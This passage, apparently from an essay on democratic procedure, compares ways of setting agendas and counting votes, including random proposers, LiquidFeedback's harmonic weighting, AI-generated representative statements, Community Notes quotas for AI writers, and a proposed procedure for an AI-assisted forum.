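| 10 | Anything from 10 to 90 | 40 | 2,347 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 1,600 |

She is indifferent between them if her loss is proportional to distance. If her loss grows faster than distance, as Gersbach and Valkanova assume by using squared distances, she prefers to propose the middle, 50, because it protects her from a large loss whoever comes next.

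If ideals are spread fairly evenly around the median, every possible first proposer insures themselves this way, and the Condorcet winner wins in two rounds. In a lopsided group, a proposer at the far end may prefer to gamble if the default is also at that end. The gamble continues only if later draws keep picking people from that end, so the chance of missing the Condorcet winner at least halves with each extra round. After six rounds, the chance that it has won exceeds 96.8%. Voters don't have to look ahead, because honest voting produces the same winners.

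The proof assumes a very large group, a single issue, limits on how lopsided opinion is, and public knowledge of how opinions are spread. It doesn't cover the forum's choice among four rules, where majorities cycle. Even so, drawing proposers by lot from the three blocs would have prevented the forum from ending up with founder's discretion. Whatever rule was in force before the last vote, any bloc drawn could have kept or proposed a rule that it preferred to founder's discretion and that would have won. Which of the other three rules the forum adopted would have depended on the draw.

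Gersbach and Valkanova suggest the method for decentralised autonomous organisations, among others. That would be risky without identity checks, since someone with 300 of a community's 1,000 accounts would win 30% of the draws. It would also take a lot of members' attention, because six rounds mean six votes on one question and few people in these organisations turn out even for a single vote.

### Thresholds and fair display

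LiquidFeedback, a free program for group decisions that dates from 2009, lets anyone propose at any time. Behrens (2014), in *The evolution of proportional representation in LiquidFeedback*, writes that he and its other inventors wanted a process with no moderator or committee that could turn a proposal away. An issue goes through four phases:

1. Members post proposals. At least one on the issue must gather enough supporters within, say, four weeks.
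2. They discuss the issue for about eight weeks, and anyone who finds the proposals biased can post a rival one.
3. After about four more weeks for verification, each proposal must pass another support threshold to reach the ballot.
4. Members rank the surviving proposals over about four weeks, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

These durations are examples, and each organisation sets its own. At the lengths given, one decision takes 20 weeks.

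Thresholds keep the ballot short, but people can still bury a proposal under others before it finds supporters. *A Finite Discourse Space for an Infinite Number of Participants*, an article in the project's journal, acknowledges that the threshold for discussion does not shorten the list of issues waiting to pass it. Limiting each member to one proposal a day helps in a small group, but in a group of 100,000, an organised 5% could still post 5,000 a day. The developers also tried sorting proposals by number of supporters. People can support as many proposals as they like, so a group of 41% could back a hundred near-copies of one proposal and push a rival with 38% support onto the last page.

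Since 2013, the program has sorted competing proposals by *harmonic weighting*. Each member has a weight of one, which the program divides equally among the unplaced proposals she supports. It puts the proposal with the lowest total at the bottom of the list, divides the weights again among the rest, and repeats until it has placed them all. Suppose 41 members support B1, B2 and B3, which are nearly identical, 38 support C, and 21 support D:

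| Proposal | Supporters | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 41 | 13.7 | 20.5 | 41 | 41 | 1 |
| C | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38, placed | 2 |
| D | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21, placed | | 3 |
| B2 | 41 | 13.7 | 20.5, placed | | | 4 |
| B3 (newest) | 41 | 13.7, placed | | | | 5 |

Ranking by number of supporters alone would have put the three copies in the top three places. Behrens states the general guarantee that if *P* people support something on the list, any group larger than *P*/(*N* + 1) whose members all support the same proposals will have one of those proposals among the first *N*. With 100 supporters in total, for example, a group of 21 is sure of a place in the top four.

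This ranking method defends well against floods of machine-written proposals. If 100 members of a faction all support 900 proposals that a chatbot wrote for them, a proposal with ten supporters who back nothing else will rank below at most ten of the 900. The method helps less with a proposal that nobody has read yet, because it has no supporters and starts at the bottom.

Members can also game it. Someone who likes a popular proposal can leave it to others and give all her support to her second choice, and if too many people do this, the popular proposal loses. The guarantee is also based on the number of accounts, so it protects a faction of fake members just as it protects a real one. An administrator would have to keep fake members out, but the developers wanted to avoid giving anyone such powers.

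Nitsche, also one of the developers, argues in *Algorithms for Good* (2022) that the sorting rules can be public because knowing them doesn't help anyone take attention from another group. The free riders are a partial exception. Neither Nitsche nor Behrens reports an experiment on whether groups that use the program end up with fairer lists.

### Five statements for a hundred people

Harmonic weighting sorts proposals people have already written. Sara Fish and colleagues wanted a similar guarantee for a list that an AI system writes, and called their approach "generative social choice". Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia describe and extend it in *Generative Social Choice*.

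Suppose 100 forum members have written down their views on AI images, and the forum wants five statements to represent them, one for every 20 people. A language model predicts how each person would rate possible statements, and writes the one it predicts the most people will rate highly. Software assigns that statement to 20 of the people who are predicted to like it and removes them from the group. The model then writes a statement for the remaining 80, and the process repeats until there are five statements. If 60 members want a ban, 20 want labels and 20 want no rule, the ban should get three statements and the other views one each.

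Under the guarantee, if 20 people would all rate some unwritten statement at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them must get a statement from the list that she rates 4 or higher. A like-minded group of that size therefore can't go entirely unrepresented, though the other 19 members could all be unhappy with what they get. A group of only 19 isn't guaranteed a statement, even if its members agree about everything.

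Statements on such a list can contradict each other, which makes it a better source of options than a bridging rule. Polis's scoring kept the clash between individual liberty and the common good out of Anthropic's public constitution, whereas such a list could have included a statement for each side. The group would still have to vote to choose between them.

Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. If 100 people share 200 words, a 40-word statement needs the support of 20 people. They also prove how the guarantee weakens when the AI makes mistakes. If the AI's drafts win at least 80% of the support that the best possible statement would, and the AI predicts ratings perfectly, the guarantee covers groups of 25 instead of 20. Errors in the predicted ratings weaken the guarantee further.

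In a pilot with hundreds of participants, the original method produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The newer version, which used GPT-4o, beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and on comments from a Polis discussion. But a community would need to know how large the errors are before it could rely on the guarantee. They are probably largest for people with unusual views, whom the guarantee is meant to help. The forum could check by asking members to rate the statements assigned to them, which takes each person a minute or two. Another AI system's opinion of the list wouldn't be enough to establish how large the errors are.

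### Giving the topic to one body and the answer to another

In 2019 the parliament of East Belgium, the country's German-speaking region of fewer than 80,000 people, set up a permanent Citizens' Council. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on a citizens' assembly, and they serve for 18 months. Residents, the parliament and the government can all suggest topics. The Council picks one and convenes a separate assembly, also drawn by lot, to write recommendations on it. The Council then tracks what politicians do with the recommendations.

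Elected politicians can't keep an awkward topic from the assembly on their own, as they can in Snohomish County. The people who choose the topic also can't write the answer they want, because others write it.

No theorem supports this arrangement. It relies on the two bodies being separate in practice, and a permanent staff that briefs both could steer both. The 24 members may also share assumptions because they have all served in the same kind of assembly. The parliament still decides what becomes law, so separation protects the assembly's agenda better than the parliament's.

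An online community could easily copy the idea by drawing a dozen members at random each quarter to choose which issues deserve a full decision. Gersbach and Valkanova suggest a version for drafting, in which two randomly chosen groups of citizens each write a proposal and the assembly picks one. Unlike a single drafting committee, each group then has a reason to write something that most of the assembly can accept.

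### Entry tests and quotas for AI writers

Community Notes on X has the most developed rules for AI systems that propose things. According to Miller and colleagues, the checks on an AI writer's 50 trial notes work like this:

- At least 95% of the notes must contain links that work.
- At least 98% must pass software that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model compares the notes with past notes that raters found helpful. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of those, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

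This test is easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that started, 13 never submitted 50 notes and only 5 failed the comparison. Another 15 passed but never published anything. The test probably keeps out broken software and casual spam, but it wouldn't stop a competent writer who wanted to push a particular view.

Quotas limit how many notes each writer can submit. A new writer may submit ten a day. If raters reject three of the last five notes on which they reached a verdict, the limit drops to five a day, and if they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two. To prevent a sudden flood, the limit also can't exceed five times the writer's recent daily average. Otherwise it depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the share of helpful notes minus the share of unhelpful ones. Human writers average 1.4%, counting only notes with enough ratings to judge. An AI writer that did no better would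 get about five notes a day.

Quotas protect raters' time, which is scarce. More than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, about the minimum a note needs to succeed. But quotas don't prevent bias. A writer whose notes were always accurate but corrected only one party's mistakes could still earn the maximum quota of 500 notes a day. The limits also apply per account, and one company can run several accounts.

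A forum could instead limit how much each person or company can propose, and require AI proposers to disclose who runs them. It should be more cautious about letting proposers whose options usually win write more of the next list, because members may soon be choosing mostly among those proposers' ideas.

### Four rules on one ballot

In the founder's forum, a series of votes led from the default, *z*, to the founder's discretion, *w*, although every bloc preferred *z*. Suppose instead that the members rank all four rules at once. The simplest way to count is the *Borda count*, which gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third:

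| Rule | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z*: label | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| *y*: separate section | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| *x*: ban | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| *w*: founder decides | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The founder's favourite, *w*, comes last. The Schulze method also eliminates it, because all three blocs prefer *z* to *w* and no chain of majorities from *w* back to *z* is as strong. But the method leaves *x*, *y* and *z* tied, because *z* beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, and *y* beats *z*, each by two blocs to one.

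The Borda count gives a clear winner here, but it is easy to manipulate. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of *y*, which every bloc ranks just below the original. With five options, a first place is worth four points, and *y* now beats *z* by 8 to 7. Under the Schulze method, *x*, *y* and *z* remain tied after the copy is added. A language model can write dozens of near-copies, so a community that lets anyone add options should avoid the Borda count. Bloc 2 could also get *y*, which it prefers to *z*, by falsely ranking *y* first and *z* last.

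A community that uses the Schulze method must decide in advance how to break such ties. If the founder had the casting vote, he would choose the ban, his second choice. It would be safer to keep the default whenever it is among the tied options, as *z* is here, and otherwise to draw lots.

As long as the default is on the ballot, *w* can't win under either method, however few other options the founder allows. He could still gain by shortening the list to *y* and *z*, because *y* would then win by two blocs to one, and he prefers *y* to *z*.

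Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, gives a more general argument for ranking everything at once. If a group settles its list first and ranks the options afterwards, protecting the result against manipulation of the list requires one of the conditions from Arrow's theorem, that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two. The only rule that meets both this condition and a minimal requirement of fair treatment declares every option equally good, whatever members think.

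Vannucci shows that if members instead rank every admissible option while they are still proposing what should be on the list, there are many fair rules that nobody can manipulate, at least for a natural class of preferences. Members waste some effort ranking options that later drop out, and the process occasionally deadlocks when majorities cycle. Vannucci also assumes that a separate procedure decides which options are admissible, so control of the agenda remains a problem in that procedure.

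### A full procedure for an AI-assisted forum

No single remedy covers proposing, drafting and choosing, but a forum can combine them. This version is for a forum of 1,000 members that knows each account belongs to a different person:

1. **Open proposals (two weeks).** Each member can have one proposal open at a time and may use AI to write it. The forum sorts proposals by harmonic weighting and also shows everyone a few new ones at random, so that an idea without supporters can find some.
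2. **Independent drafters (three days).** Two AI models from different companies and five members drawn by lot each write up to two options from the same proposals. They don't see one another's drafts.
3. **Links to the inputs.** Each drafter attaches to every option the proposals and comments it draws on, and lists the proposals it left out.
4. **Discussion and omitted options (two weeks).** Members write down a first view and then discuss the options in small mixed groups. Any 20 members can add an option in their own words, and nobody may refuse or edit it unless it is unlawful. Each member can back only one addition. A late addition extends the discussion by a week, but only once.
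5. **One ballot (one week).** Members rank all the options and the default in secret. The forum shuffles the order for each voter and counts by the Schulze method, with the rule for ties above.
6. **A public log.** The forum publishes every proposal, anything a moderator removed and why, the instructions and model versions that the AI drafters used, all their drafts, and the count for each pair of options.

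The log should contain the pairwise counts, which are enough to recompute the winner, but not the individual rankings. Eight options can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so if the rankings were published, someone buying votes could tell each seller to use a particular order for the bottom places and then look for it in the log.

These steps differ in how much supports them:

| Step | What it rests on | Main cost |
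|---|---|---|
| Open proposals, sorted by harmonic weighting | A proof about display positions. No trial shows that it leads to better decisions | About four minutes for each member to read ten short proposals |
| Independent drafters | Indirect evidence: separate groups make different errors, but different AI models share some biases | A few hours for each of the five members, and a small computing bill |
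| Links to the inputs | Argument only | Little to produce, but checking one option may take half an hour |
| Right to add an omitted option | Theory about single proposers, and Debian's experience that such a right works in practice | A longer ballot, and up to a week's delay |
| One ranked ballot with the default | Proof, for the order of voting. Evidence from Oregon that a bad default gives a proposer power | About eight minutes to read eight options of 250 words, plus the ranking |
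| Public log | Argument, and cases in which outsiders found a bias because a company had published its instructions | Some staff time, and readers willing to look |

The process takes about five and a half weeks, close to the length of Debian's AI vote and far less than LiquidFeedback's 20 weeks. Reading for the final ballot alone takes members more than 130 hours in total. A forum can justify that much time for a rule that will last for years, but not for a minor choice such as the colour of a button.

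The links are the step most likely to disappoint. A link from an option to 15 comments shows that the drafter didn't invent it, but not that the comments are typical or that the option represents them fairly. The list of unused proposals is more useful, because members who find their idea there know they have to add it themselves. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* argues that a group should document each step from input to outcome, partly because politicians find it easier to ignore results that nobody can trace. That is plausible, but members may not read the documentation. Few of Habermolt's users ever corrected what their agent had written. To make sure that someone checks the log for each decision, the forum could draw two members by lot to do it.

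A lower threshold for adding options protects smaller groups but lets a faction lengthen the ballot until people give up reading it. If each of 1,000 members backs one addition, a threshold of 20 allows 50 new options, and a threshold of 50 allows 20. Debian manages with a threshold of six people, including the proposer, but its developers know each other and mostly want the process to work. A large open platform should probably start with a higher threshold.

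An operator could still cheat by registering fake members, running different instructions from the ones it published, or leaving entries out of the log. Outsiders could rerun the published instructions on the same proposals and compare the drafts, but language models vary enough between runs that only a large difference would indicate cheating. The right to add an option is a more reliable safeguard, because members can use it without knowing what went wrong with the draft list.

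For everyday matters, the forum could let its moderators decide and allow any 20 members to call for the full procedure within a month. If even that is too much work, it should at least keep the default on the ballot and the right to add an option. These add little work when the draft list is good, since few people will add to it, and members don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the list.
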